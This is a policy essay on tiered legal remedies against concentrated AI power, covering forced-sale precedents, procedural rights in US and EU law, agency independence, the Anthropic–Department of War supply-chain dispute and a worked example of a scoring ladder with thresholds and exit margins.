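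The companies couldn't use the hearings to stall indefinitely. After more than a year, both proposed milder plans and asked the SEC to consider them first. The SEC rejected the plans as inadequate on their face, without holding a hearing on them, and issued its orders. The Court approved, and also gave great weight to the SEC's choice of remedy. Judges have since become more suspicious of agencies that claim large powers under vague laws, so a modern statute should explicitly authorize the agency to order a separation.

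The law against TikTok is closer to an automatic forced sale. In April 2024, Congress gave ByteDance 270 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't sell, American companies would be barred from supporting the app. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The Court relied on the danger that China could make ByteDance hand over data on 170 million Americans, and stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote separately, pointed out that the government had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok.

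This precedent helps little against an American AI company with no foreign adversary behind it. Even under this law, passing a numerical threshold doesn't by itself trigger a sale. The law can apply to another foreign-controlled app if the company behind it has more than a million monthly users, but the president must first decide, after a public notice and a report to Congress, that the app is a significant threat to national security. The precedent still shows the value of trying something milder first, and the lower tiers of a ladder would create a record of having done so.

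TikTok had offered to let the government shut it down temporarily if it broke a security agreement. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington that had heard the case first, thought that involving officials in the daily running of a communications platform would raise free-speech problems of its own, and that a sale would avoid them. This reasoning favours separation, because long-term supervision of a popular chatbot could raise the same concern.

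Enforcement did not follow automatically from the deadline either. *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025) reported that President Biden would not enforce it because his term ended the next day. TikTok went offline and quickly returned, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and control of the American business changed hands only in January 2026, a year late.

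### Presumptions, compensation, named companies and juries

American courts have sometimes forbidden irrebuttable presumptions, which treat one fact as proof of another and allow no evidence against it. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut rule that treated some students as non-residents for as long as they studied there, even if they had moved to the state for good. Two years later it refused to extend this reasoning to an ordinary condition for social security benefits, because nearly every fixed rule gives the wrong result in some cases. The wording of an AI statute could therefore matter. If it bars any company with more than 20% of computing capacity from buying another AI company, it sets a rule about acquisitions, but if it calls such a company "conclusively dangerous", the company may ask for a chance to prove otherwise.

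The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes property. A forced sale usually meets this requirement because the owner keeps the proceeds. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's takings claim partly because TikTok still had a brand, users and software to sell. In *North American*, the Supreme Court relied on safeguards against unfair or rushed sales, and noted that a utility group could often distribute the shares to its own shareholders instead of selling them. Senator Sanders's separation bill would be more vulnerable to a takings claim because its 90-day deadline is far shorter than the year or more that the utility groups had.

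A surcharge in kind, under which a company sets aside machines for universities and public bodies, carries a different risk. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. Courts might treat computing capacity the same way, although they would have little objection to a tax paid in money.

Congress may not pass a "bill of attainder", a law that punishes a particular person without a trial. A law can name a company and still be valid. According to the D.C. Circuit, judges ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress clearly meant to punish. TikTok's challenge failed on all three points, in part because the company could return to the American market at any time by completing a sale. For AI, a general threshold would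 still be safer than naming companies, since it would give them less reason to suspect revenge.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the department's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude Claude from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contractual limits on Claude's use. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld it a month later, with one judge dissenting. A published threshold would have given the department less freedom to choose its target, an advantage of automatic triggers that their critics tend to overlook.

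A fine can require more procedure than a breakup, which judges have long ordered without juries. The SEC used an in-house judge to fine the investment manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to a jury trial because the fine served to punish and deter rather than to compensate victims, and because the SEC's charges closely resembled a traditional fraud claim. It is less clear how far the ruling extends beyond fraud, but a tiered system for AI should not count on an agency being able to fine companies automatically for false or missing reports.

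### What EU law requires

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. It also gives a company the right to be heard before an EU authority takes an individual decision against it, and to challenge that decision in court. As in the United States, legislators don't have to hear every company before passing a general law. Under the DMA, a company can contest its designation in advance, but only with arguments that meet the strict standard ByteDance failed to meet. It also gets at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings that it has broken the rules.

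These rights can be restricted, but only proportionately. A restriction must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well, and its burden must not outweigh its benefit. Ordinary EU competition law applies this test to structural remedies, which the European Commission can impose only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. If a score automatically triggered a sale, nobody would have checked whether a behavioural remedy, such as an access duty, could solve the problem.

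Courts have tended to uphold access duties. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria, and EU law required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news for no more than the extra cost of giving access. The Court of Justice upheld the duty in 2013 because it left Sky free to exploit its rights and served the public's interest in information. A duty to share search data at cost follows similar logic, but judges might scrutinize more closely a duty that made a company rent out its scarcest machines.

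EU legislators have also imposed separation by general rule. A 2009 law required electricity companies to separate their transmission networks from power generation, without proof that each had abused its network. But it let governments choose milder forms of separation for existing companies, such as handing the network to an independent operator.

Europe's most drastic step without a prior hearing was also in banking. In June 2017, EU authorities found that Banco Popular was failing and sold it overnight to Santander for one euro. Shareholders lost everything. The General Court upheld the decision in 2022, accepting that consulting them first would have endangered the rescue. Their property claim was weak because their shares would probably have been worthless in a bankruptcy. Shareholders in a dominant AI company would probably have a stronger claim, because the company would be worth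 a great deal.

### How to move fast without skipping the decision

People who want remedies to take effect quickly can accept all this and still object that a right to be heard tends to be used for delay. There are several good answers to this objection in existing law.

The simplest automatic response is to open a case. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that an oil company could not challenge the FTC in court merely for starting proceedings against it, because the agency had not yet decided anything. The European Court of Justice reached the same conclusion in 1981 about a case against IBM. A company that crossed a threshold would therefore have little to challenge until the authority reached a decision, unless it argued that the authority itself was unconstitutional.

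Interim measures can preserve the status quo in the meantime. The EU and Italian orders on WhatsApp show that such measures can also protect rivals' access, but both authorities first had to make a case for urgency. A statute could presume urgency once a company's score had stayed high for several quarters, provided the company got a prompt chance to rebut the presumption.

Fixed deadlines help only if something happens when they pass. In American merger control, a company may usually complete its deal once the waiting period ends, so delay by the agency favours the company. A ladder of interventions could reverse that default by keeping a temporary freeze in force until the authority decides. The company should then be able to ask a court to lift the freeze if the authority takes too long. Otherwise, officials could punish a company by never deciding.

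Finally, a remedy can take effect during an appeal unless a court stays it, as EU decisions normally do already. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend TikTok's designation while it sued, but the court's president refused in February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. American law varies the rule by type of remedy, almost exactly as a ladder needs. An FTC order about a company's conduct normally takes effect after 60 days even if the company appeals, unless the FTC or a court grants a stay. An order to sell a business has to wait until the appeals are over.

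Together, these rules suggest how much each tier could leave to a number.

| Tier | What could follow from the number alone | What would need a decision about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit | The duty itself | Disputes over the count, and penalties for refusing |
| Mandatory review | The duty to notify and wait | Whether to block the plan |
| Access duties | A case with a deadline, or simple duties that a legislature has already written | Terms and prices made for one company |
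| Limits on growth or acquisitions | A short freeze, or a statutory ban on large acquisitions | A lasting cap on the company's own growth |
| Structural remedies | A case with a deadline, and a duty to file a separation plan | The sale |

A score could still affect the decision about a sale by shifting the burden of proof. A company whose score had stayed high for years might have to show that separation would cost too much, as utility groups had to do under the 1935 law if they wanted to keep an extra system. That seems compatible with American law as long as the company gets a real hearing. In the EU, the authority would probably still have to show that no milder remedy would work.

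## Who would carry out each tier, and what if the government is gaining the power?

Whoever carries out a tier needs legal authority, information about the company, enough skilled staff, and the independence to act even when the company has powerful allies. No existing body has all of these for every tier.

| Tier | Most suitable executor | Authority today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit | A regulator that can demand data, with a statistical office to check it | Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York | A general duty to report computing capacity and dependent customers |
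| Mandatory review | A competition agency | Merger control | Reach over licences, group hires and supply contracts |
| Access duties | A specialised regulator with engineers | The DMA; in the United States, mainly court orders after a lawsuit | Staff and, in the United States, a statute |
| Limits on growth or acquisitions | A competition agency applying a cap that a legislature has set | Power to challenge particular mergers | A law that caps growth |
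| Structural remedies | A court, or an agency under a specific statute | Antitrust courts; the European Commission after repeated breaches | Speed, and a way to deal with power gained lawfully |

Statistical offices have the best practices for scoring because they publish their methods and release figures on fixed dates. But American law generally forbids them to share confidential survey answers with enforcers, because businesses would otherwise stop answering honestly. A figure that could lead to an access duty would therefore need its own reporting rule.

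Competition agencies are good at questioning a company's account of itself, but they work case by case. Sector regulators know their industry well and can grow too close to it. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railroads, but by the mid-twentieth century it was protecting railroads and established truckers from cheaper competitors. Courts are harder to pressure, but they have few technical staff and can decide only the cases brought to them. Only a legislature can create most of the missing powers, though it is poorly suited to judging one company's AI systems.

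### Staff and money

When the European Commission proposed the DMA in 2020, it planned for 80 full-time staff to enforce it. The DMA covered 23 services at the end of 2025, so that would be three or four people for each. The DSA's funding is more secure because the largest platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision, which the DMA does not require.

In the United States, the FTC had a budget of about $426 million in fiscal 2025, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had about $233 million. Together, the two budgets equal less than 17 hours of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. In May 2025 the FTC had 1,221 employees, down from 1,315, and its chairman was aiming for about 1,100. Those employees also handle fraud and privacy.

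A small agency can still win a large case, as the Justice Department did twice against Google. The staff shortage matters most for access duties, which need engineers for as long as the duty lasts. A separation needs many people for a few years and fewer afterwards, which is a practical argument for it regardless of how dangerous the company is.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

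On 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down FTC commissioners' legal protection from dismissal without cause, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses it must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, all of which the Court counts as executive. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when creating independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies without cause.

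A president can therefore dismiss officials who open a case against a friendly AI company and appoint people who will open one against a critic. He may not have to dismiss anyone, since officials who want to keep their jobs can guess his wishes. The majority answered this worry by arguing that officials who don't answer to the president don't answer to voters either, and often end up serving Congress instead. That is a serious argument, and a president elected to restrain AI companies could now act faster, but voters will rarely notice when an agency quietly drops a case.

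On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. It would be risky for Congress to give AI scoring and enforcement to the Federal Reserve, even though it already scores banks. The exception depends on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the country's first national banks, and those banks had no role like ordering others to share computers.

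The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. Suppose a commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and an order to sell a business takes four votes. The president's party then needs at least one opponent's vote. But if the president dismisses both opponents, as he did at the FTC, the commission has too few members to order a sale. Such a rule protects companies from a partisan breakup, but it also lets a president block every breakup. It makes sense only for the highest tiers, because at lower tiers it would let a president stop the commission from even collecting reports.

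### Pressure on Brussels

The EU treaties forbid European commissioners from taking instructions from any government. However, the 27 commissioners who adopt a DMA fine are also responsible for trade talks, so a foreign government can threaten Europe's exports to influence its competition policy.

The United States has done this openly. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed the fine over Google's advertising tools, which the Commission issued a few days later. President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

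The Commission has kept acting, as its July 2026 fines on Google show. Pressure probably affects the timing and size of penalties more than whether the Commission imposes them, though nobody outside the Commission can tell how large the July fines would otherwise have been. A separate enforcement agency with no role in trade would be harder to threaten. German politicians have long proposed one for competition cases, but EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand over, so a full transfer might require changing the treaties.

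### Anthropic and the Department of War

All of this assumes that the government wants to restrain AI power, but it may want that power for itself. Stead and Hobbs describe how a government could combine AI with its security forces to repress its citizens, or take control of AI systems through "policy, force or coercion". They call the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) a "warning shot".

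The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

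Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The department argued that Anthropic, a private company, was trying to gain a veto over military operations, which belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the memorandum behind the designation, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael doubted that the company would keep its software running in a crisis.

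Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to a particular operation, and suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. It could not see, alter or switch off a model the department had already installed. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

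The courts in California and Washington disagreed partly because they applied different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Michael had written to Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

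In September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld a second designation under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives, since Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department can't use old versions forever. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law is about sabotage and deception, and that the majority's reading would leave Anthropic's replacement with the same choice between obeying and being called a threat.

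In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

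Each side was describing a real form of AI power. An army that depends on one model gives its supplier influence over how it fights, and the department could reasonably refuse to accept that. But it could have solved the problem by buying from another supplier, which Lin's ruling still allows. Telling thousands of contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic did not make the army less dependent, and mainly made it harder for a company to refuse the department.

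One company's refusal is also a weak check on a government, because a competitor may agree instead. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. When a government and a dominant company want the same thing, neither has a reason to start a case against the other.

### What could restrain a government

A fine on a government department moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another. Fines on governments can work when a higher authority collects them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a ruling on asylum, and the Commission can deduct unpaid fines from a member state's EU funds. The US government has no such authority above it. Breakups are no better suited to governments, because an army can't be split up and sold to competitors as a company can.

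Most tiers do have a rough equivalent for a government.

| Tier for a company | Equivalent for a government | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit | Reports to the legislature, public lists of AI uses, inspectors general | Secrecy covers the most important uses |
| Mandatory review | Approval by a court or committee before certain uses | Judges may hear only the government's side |
| Access duties | Comparable AI tools for the legislature, courts and auditors | The executive may buy and run the tools |
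| Limits on growth | Bans on spending, purchases or particular uses | A banned programme can continue under another name |
| Structural remedies | Different agencies for collecting data, running AI systems and using force | One president may direct them all |

The Anthropic dispute tested the reporting duty. The law at issue in California required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain the basis for his decision to congressional committees. He sent the committees letters, but neither they nor anything else in the record described what milder measures the department had considered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Congress could strengthen such duties by making the underlying power lapse after, say, 60 days unless the committees had received a full explanation.

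Spending bans are stronger because officials can't lawfully spend money that the legislature has refused. In 2003 Congress cut off most funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal records for signs of terrorism. Journalists later found that parts of the research had moved to the National Security Agency. A ban therefore has to forbid a use, such as tracking Americans in bulk without a warrant, rather than a named project.

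Inspectors general, who audit departments from inside, can often see classified systems that outsiders can't. But a president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is safer from dismissal but depends more on departments' cooperation.

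Judges can overrule the executive, but they hesitate when it cites national security. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. It weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's AI purchases during an active conflict. Anthropic was able to sue, but someone the government secretly monitors with AI usually can't, because in 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by people who could not show that the government was intercepting their messages.

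### Protecting a ladder from the people who run it

The body that measures concentration could be separate from the one that carries out the response, as in bank regulation, where an international committee calculates scores and national authorities impose requirements. This stops an agency from adjusting a number to suit a decision it has already made, but only if the scorer is protected from dismissal over unwelcome results. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

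Congress could assign the scoring to the Government Accountability Office, but a Supreme Court precedent is an obstacle. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts when the budget deficit was too high, and gave the head of that office the final say on the calculations. The Court struck this part down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because an official whom Congress could remove was telling the president what to do. An American scorer therefore probably can't be independent of the president and also issue binding scores. Congress could instead attach duties to figures that companies declare themselves, and let the office check them in public. It could also require that a high score be sent to Congress for a vote within a fixed time.

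A law can let several bodies start a case. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, three member states together can ask the European Commission to investigate whether a company should be designated a gatekeeper. The Commission must examine the request within four months, but it can decline to investigate. American law goes further by letting state attorneys general and injured companies sue on their own.

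The right of other bodies to continue a case matters when a national agency yields to pressure. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed two senior antitrust officials after an internal fight over a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy a competitor, Juniper. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had got their way. State attorneys general then asked the court to let them examine how the settlement came about. But continuing a case doesn't guarantee a better result. Nine states and the District of Columbia rejected the federal settlement with Microsoft in 2001, and the judge gave them little more than the settlement had. Elected attorneys general can also have partisan motives, which would do less damage if many bodies could open a case but one court decided it.

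**Preventing selective use.** American courts rarely accept a claim that officials singled someone out, partly because the target has to show that officials spared others in the same position. Published scores would help a company show this. Suppose the threshold is 30, three companies score 40, 38 and 33, and the agency opens a case only against the last, whose chief executive has just criticised the president. That company could point to the two with higher scores. A statute could go further and make the agency take companies in order of score, or publish its reasons for skipping one. The same list would expose a company that criticised the president only so that it could call any later case revenge.

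No safeguard inside the ladder would have helped Anthropic, because the government used procurement law instead. A statute on AI power would have to cover procurement too. It could let any agency stop buying a product, but forbid agencies to tell others to stop unless a court agrees that there is evidence of sabotage. This would slow the government's response to a hostile supplier somewhat, so the statute would need an emergency exception lasting days.

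### Why there is no international executor

No international body could order Google or Alibaba to share its computers. A treaty could create such a body, but only if the countries where the largest AI companies are based agreed, and those countries tend to see their companies as a national advantage. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Even a working tribunal needs its strongest members' support. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

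Shared scoring with national enforcement is more realistic. Governments could agree on how to count a leased machine, so that a company's share would not depend on which country was counting. They could also impose duties together. A country that provides 2% of a company's revenue can't easily impose an access duty alone, since the company might prefer to leave. If ten such countries imposed the same duty on the same day, leaving them all would cost the company 20% of its revenue. A shared score would also make it embarrassing for a government to shield its own national champion, but embarrassment doesn't always make governments act. For example, the United States was still working on its version of bank capital standards that the Basel Committee had completed in 2017.

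A shared score could not force a sale in a country that opposed it, and would work worst when applied to governments themselves. Banks report to the Basel Committee's members because their supervisors require it, but nobody can require an army to report its AI systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to count physical material, which is easier than judging what a model can do, yet North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

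## A worked ladder from score to response

The ladder below is an invented example. Its thresholds are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not recommendations.

The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of a company's percentage shares of AI computing capacity, users, AI revenue, and customers who could not change supplier within six months. The last is the hardest to count but can matter a great deal. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing. The example assumes accurate data and agreed weights, which regulators don't yet have.

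| Score | What follows | How automatic it is | Executor | Deadline | Right of challenge | Exit: two yearly scores at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Disclosure and audit | Fully | A regulator, using scores from a separate office | First report after 3 months | Dispute the count within 30 days; ask a neutral reviewer about sensitive demands | 12 |
| 25 | Review of acquisitions and major partnerships | The duty to notify and wait is automatic; the verdict on a deal is not | Competition agency | 60 days per deal | Appeal to a court if the agency blocks a deal | 22 |
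| 35 | Presumption in favour of access duties | The presumption and a standstill on existing access are automatic; the terms are not | Specialised regulator | 2 months to rebut, 9 months to set terms, 6 more to comply | Rebut the presumption first; appeal against the terms later | 32 |
| 45 | Limit on acquisitions | A temporary freeze is automatic; a lasting limit is not | Competition agency | Decision within 60 days | Hearing within 30 days; a court can lift the freeze if the decision is late | 42 |
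| 55 | Structural inquiry | Only the opening | Competition agency investigates, a court decides | Findings within 12 months | Full hearing before any order; a sale waits for the appeals | 52 |

The tiers are cumulative, so a company that scores 46 has the duties of the first four tiers. The limit at 45 covers any acquisition that would add more than half a point to the company's score, such as buying a firm with over 2% of the world's computing capacity. The company can still build data centers and win customers, so it could reach 55 without buying another firm.

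Shares of a market add up to 100, so at most six companies could score 15 or more at once, four could score 25, two could score 35 or 45, and only one could score 55. These thresholds may be too high. Kirkwood puts Amazon's share of the world cloud market at around 28%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 14%. On that indicator alone, Amazon would face review of its deals, Microsoft would only have to report, and Google would have no duties. Yet the EU has imposed access duties on Amazon and Microsoft. If that decision is right, the threshold for access duties should be lower than 35, at least for cloud computing.

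### Three tests for making a step automatic

How much of each step should follow from the score alone depends on how much harm a mistaken trigger would do, whether the authority could undo the step, and how much judgment it takes to decide what the step involves.

Disclosure does well on all three criteria because a mistaken requirement does little harm and is easy to cancel, and every company can fill in the same form. Publication can't be undone, so companies should give sensitive figures to the regulator in confidence.

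In deal review, the tests give different answers for the duty to notify and the decision whether to block. Having to notify officials of a harmless deal delays it by a few weeks, and a company already knows when it is buying another company. Deciding whether a deal would harm anyone takes a lot of judgment, and the companies may never be able to revive a deal that was blocked.

Access duties need the most drafting because someone has to decide what the company shares, with whom and at what price, and a standard list of duties can fit badly. Kirkwood notes that only a few of the DMA's duties, such as those on moving data and switching between software, clearly suit cloud services. Sharing is also hard to undo. For these reasons, a score of 35 only shifts the burden of proof and starts the clock.

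One part of the access tier can still be automatic. From the day the score appears, the company may not withdraw access that rivals already have, except in a security emergency. This standstill imposes little burden, is easy to lift, and requires no drafting because the existing terms continue. It would have stopped Meta from shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp while authorities studied the case.

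A freeze on acquisitions is potentially more expensive than an access duty, since a seller may back out. But "buy nothing large for 60 days" needs almost no judgment, so it can start sooner. Responses therefore don't become steadily less automatic up the ladder. At a score of 55, all three tests count against an automatic sale. Opening an inquiry is a much smaller step, although it could still frighten investors and customers.

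### A jump from 22 to 46

Suppose a company scored 22 last year. This year its quarterly averages are 22, 28, 40 and 46, because it added a group of data centers and signed an exclusive contract with a large laboratory. Its average for the year is 34, which would trigger only a review of its deals. Averaging over the year makes scores harder to manipulate at year-end, but it also masks rapid growth. The scoring office in this example therefore uses the higher of the full-year and last-quarter averages, and publishes a score of 46.

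To compare the timetable with a real one, suppose it publishes on 18 November 2025, the day the European Commission opened its cloud investigations.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Review of deals, the standstill on existing access and the freeze on large purchases all begin |
| 18 December 2025 | Last day for a hearing on the freeze |
| 17 January 2026 | The agency's decision on a longer limit is due |
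| 18 January 2026 | The company's evidence against access duties is due |
| 18 August 2026 | The regulator's access terms are due |
| 18 February 2027 | The company must comply with them |

Disclosure doesn't appear because the company has been reporting since its score passed 15. The regulator should have learned about the new data centers from the company's earlier reports, well before they opened.

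The Commission was slower with the cloud companies, whose duties begin in June 2027. At that pace, this company's access duties would start almost four months later than the ladder requires. A presumption should save some of that time, but the Commission's decision did no more than place Amazon and Microsoft in the regulated class. A regulator would need ample staff to do that and also write special terms for a company within nine months.

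Even if everyone meets the deadlines, rivals wait 15 months for new access. If the company's score rises by another 24 points in that time, it will reach 70 in November 2026, and the structural inquiry will open three months before the access duties begin. The tiers must therefore be able to run in parallel. If a regulator had to wait for access duties to fail before opening an inquiry, the fastest-growing companies would gain the most from the delay.

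### Staying at 34.8 with a partner's help

Another company has activity worth 35.6 points. On 1 December it transfers data centers with 3.2% of the world's AI computing capacity to a partner. Computing capacity counts for a quarter of the score, so the company's score on 31 December is 34.8.

A regulator that measured only on the last day of the year would miss the transfer. A yearly average would reveal it, because the company scored 35.6 for eleven months and averaged 35.5 for the year. If it had moved the machines on 1 October, its last quarter would have averaged 34.8, but the full year would still have averaged 35.4. To bring its yearly average below the threshold, it would have had to move them before April. Banking regulation is moving the same way. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing.

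If the company makes the transfer on 1 January and leaves the machines there, averaging no longer helps, and the outcome depends on whose machines they are. The bank score treats a whole banking group as one unit. The DMA similarly counts all businesses under direct or indirect control as one company, and it defines control as the possibility of "exercising decisive influence". It also forbids companies to split a service by contractual, technical or any other means to get below the thresholds, and lets the Commission designate them even if they do. These rules would cover a subsidiary and most joint ventures that the company runs.

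They might not catch an independent partner that leases all the machines back to the company. To fix this, the scoring office could assign machines to whoever has the right to use them. The company would then be back at 35.6, however little of the partner it owned. A partner that sells half its capacity to the company and half to others is a harder case. The office could count only the company's half, which would add 0.4 points and bring the score to 35.2.

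If the partner really is free to serve anyone, the score should stay at 34.8. The company has given up control over 3.2% of the world's capacity, which is what the ladder is meant to achieve. Whether it did so to avoid a duty hardly matters. Regulators should focus their suspicion on transfers that change the owner on paper but leave the same people deciding who may use the machines.

The office should also keep the decimal in the score. The Basel method rounds a bank's score to the nearest whole point, which would turn 34.8 here into 35. Rounding is harmless for banks because half a point on their scale is 0.005% of the world's activity, but on this scale it is 0.5%.

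### A mistaken score of 36

A third company scores 36, but its true score is 34. The scoring office mistakenly added two points for a group of data centers with 8% of the world's capacity, which went back to their owner when the company's lease ended.

The company already had to report and submit its deals for review, so the error changes only the access tier. The company has 30 days to dispute the count and the office has 30 days to answer, so the mistake should be corrected before the rebuttal is due and long before any rival receives data. Suppose the company spends $2 million on lawyers and engineers to prepare its rebuttal, and loses $1 million because the standstill makes it keep serving a rival on old terms. If the office was at fault, it should pay the $3 million.

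The same error could do much more harm in a higher tier. A company with a true score of 44 that was measured at 46 might lose a large acquisition during the freeze, and correcting the score later would not bring the seller back. That is a reason to let a company request an urgent recount if it has already signed a deal.

Existing systems allow for such errors. National authorities validate the figures that banks send them, according to the Basel Committee (2025), and banks that publish their figures have to warn that they may restate them. Under the DMA, the Commission may repeal a designation at any time if it was based on incomplete or incorrect information, but it is not required to. If companies enter a tier automatically, corrections must be automatic too. Otherwise, a company placed in a tier by mistake could need an official's decision to leave it.

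The correction also has to be separate from the exit rule, which requires two yearly scores of 32 or less before a company can leave the access tier. This company's true score is 34. If the office treated the correction as an ordinary fall, the company could stay in a tier it should never have entered for as long as its score stayed at 34. A corrected score should instead cancel the trigger from the beginning.

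Finally, the data centers still count toward the world total. Their new owner now has another 8% of computing capacity, and its score might rise from 24 to 26, which would make it subject to deal review. The new owner took no part in the first company's dispute, so it should get its own 30 days to challenge the result.

### Why leaving takes longer than entering

An exit rule with a margin stops a company from moving in and out of a tier because of small changes in its score. The table shows six yearly scores for a company near the access threshold.

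| Year | Score | If 35 is the only line | With the exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | Enters | Enters |
| 2 | 34.7 | Leaves | Stays |
| 3 | 35.3 | Enters again | Stays |
| 4 | 34.6 | Leaves again | Stays |
| 5 | 31.8 | Outside | Stays (one low score) |
| 6 | 31.5 | Outside | Leaves (two low scores) |

With a single threshold, the company would build a system for sharing its data, close it a year later and then have to rebuild it. Few rivals would invest in a product that depended on access to that data. The company would also have a strong reason to arrange a low score every other year.

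Something like this happened in banking, where the bands have no exit margin. The 2024 list moved Bank of America from a 2.0% band to a 1.5% band, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Assigns Lower Capital Requirement to Bank of America* (2024). The 2025 list moved it back, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025), and it was still in the 2.0% band in 2026. A rule requiring two low scores in a row would have kept it there throughout. The switch probably made little difference to the bank, because the second American method usually gives a higher surcharge. An access duty would be much more expensive to switch on and off than a capital requirement.

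The right margin depends on how accurate the score is. Suppose the scoring office's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. A company whose true score is 35 will then score below 35 about half the time, but 32 or lower only about once in 740 years. The chance of two such scores in a row would be about one in 550,000 if the errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, since an office that miscounts leases one year is likely to do so the next. If the standard deviation were three points, the chance of a score of 32 or lower would be 16% in any year, and a three-point margin would be too small.

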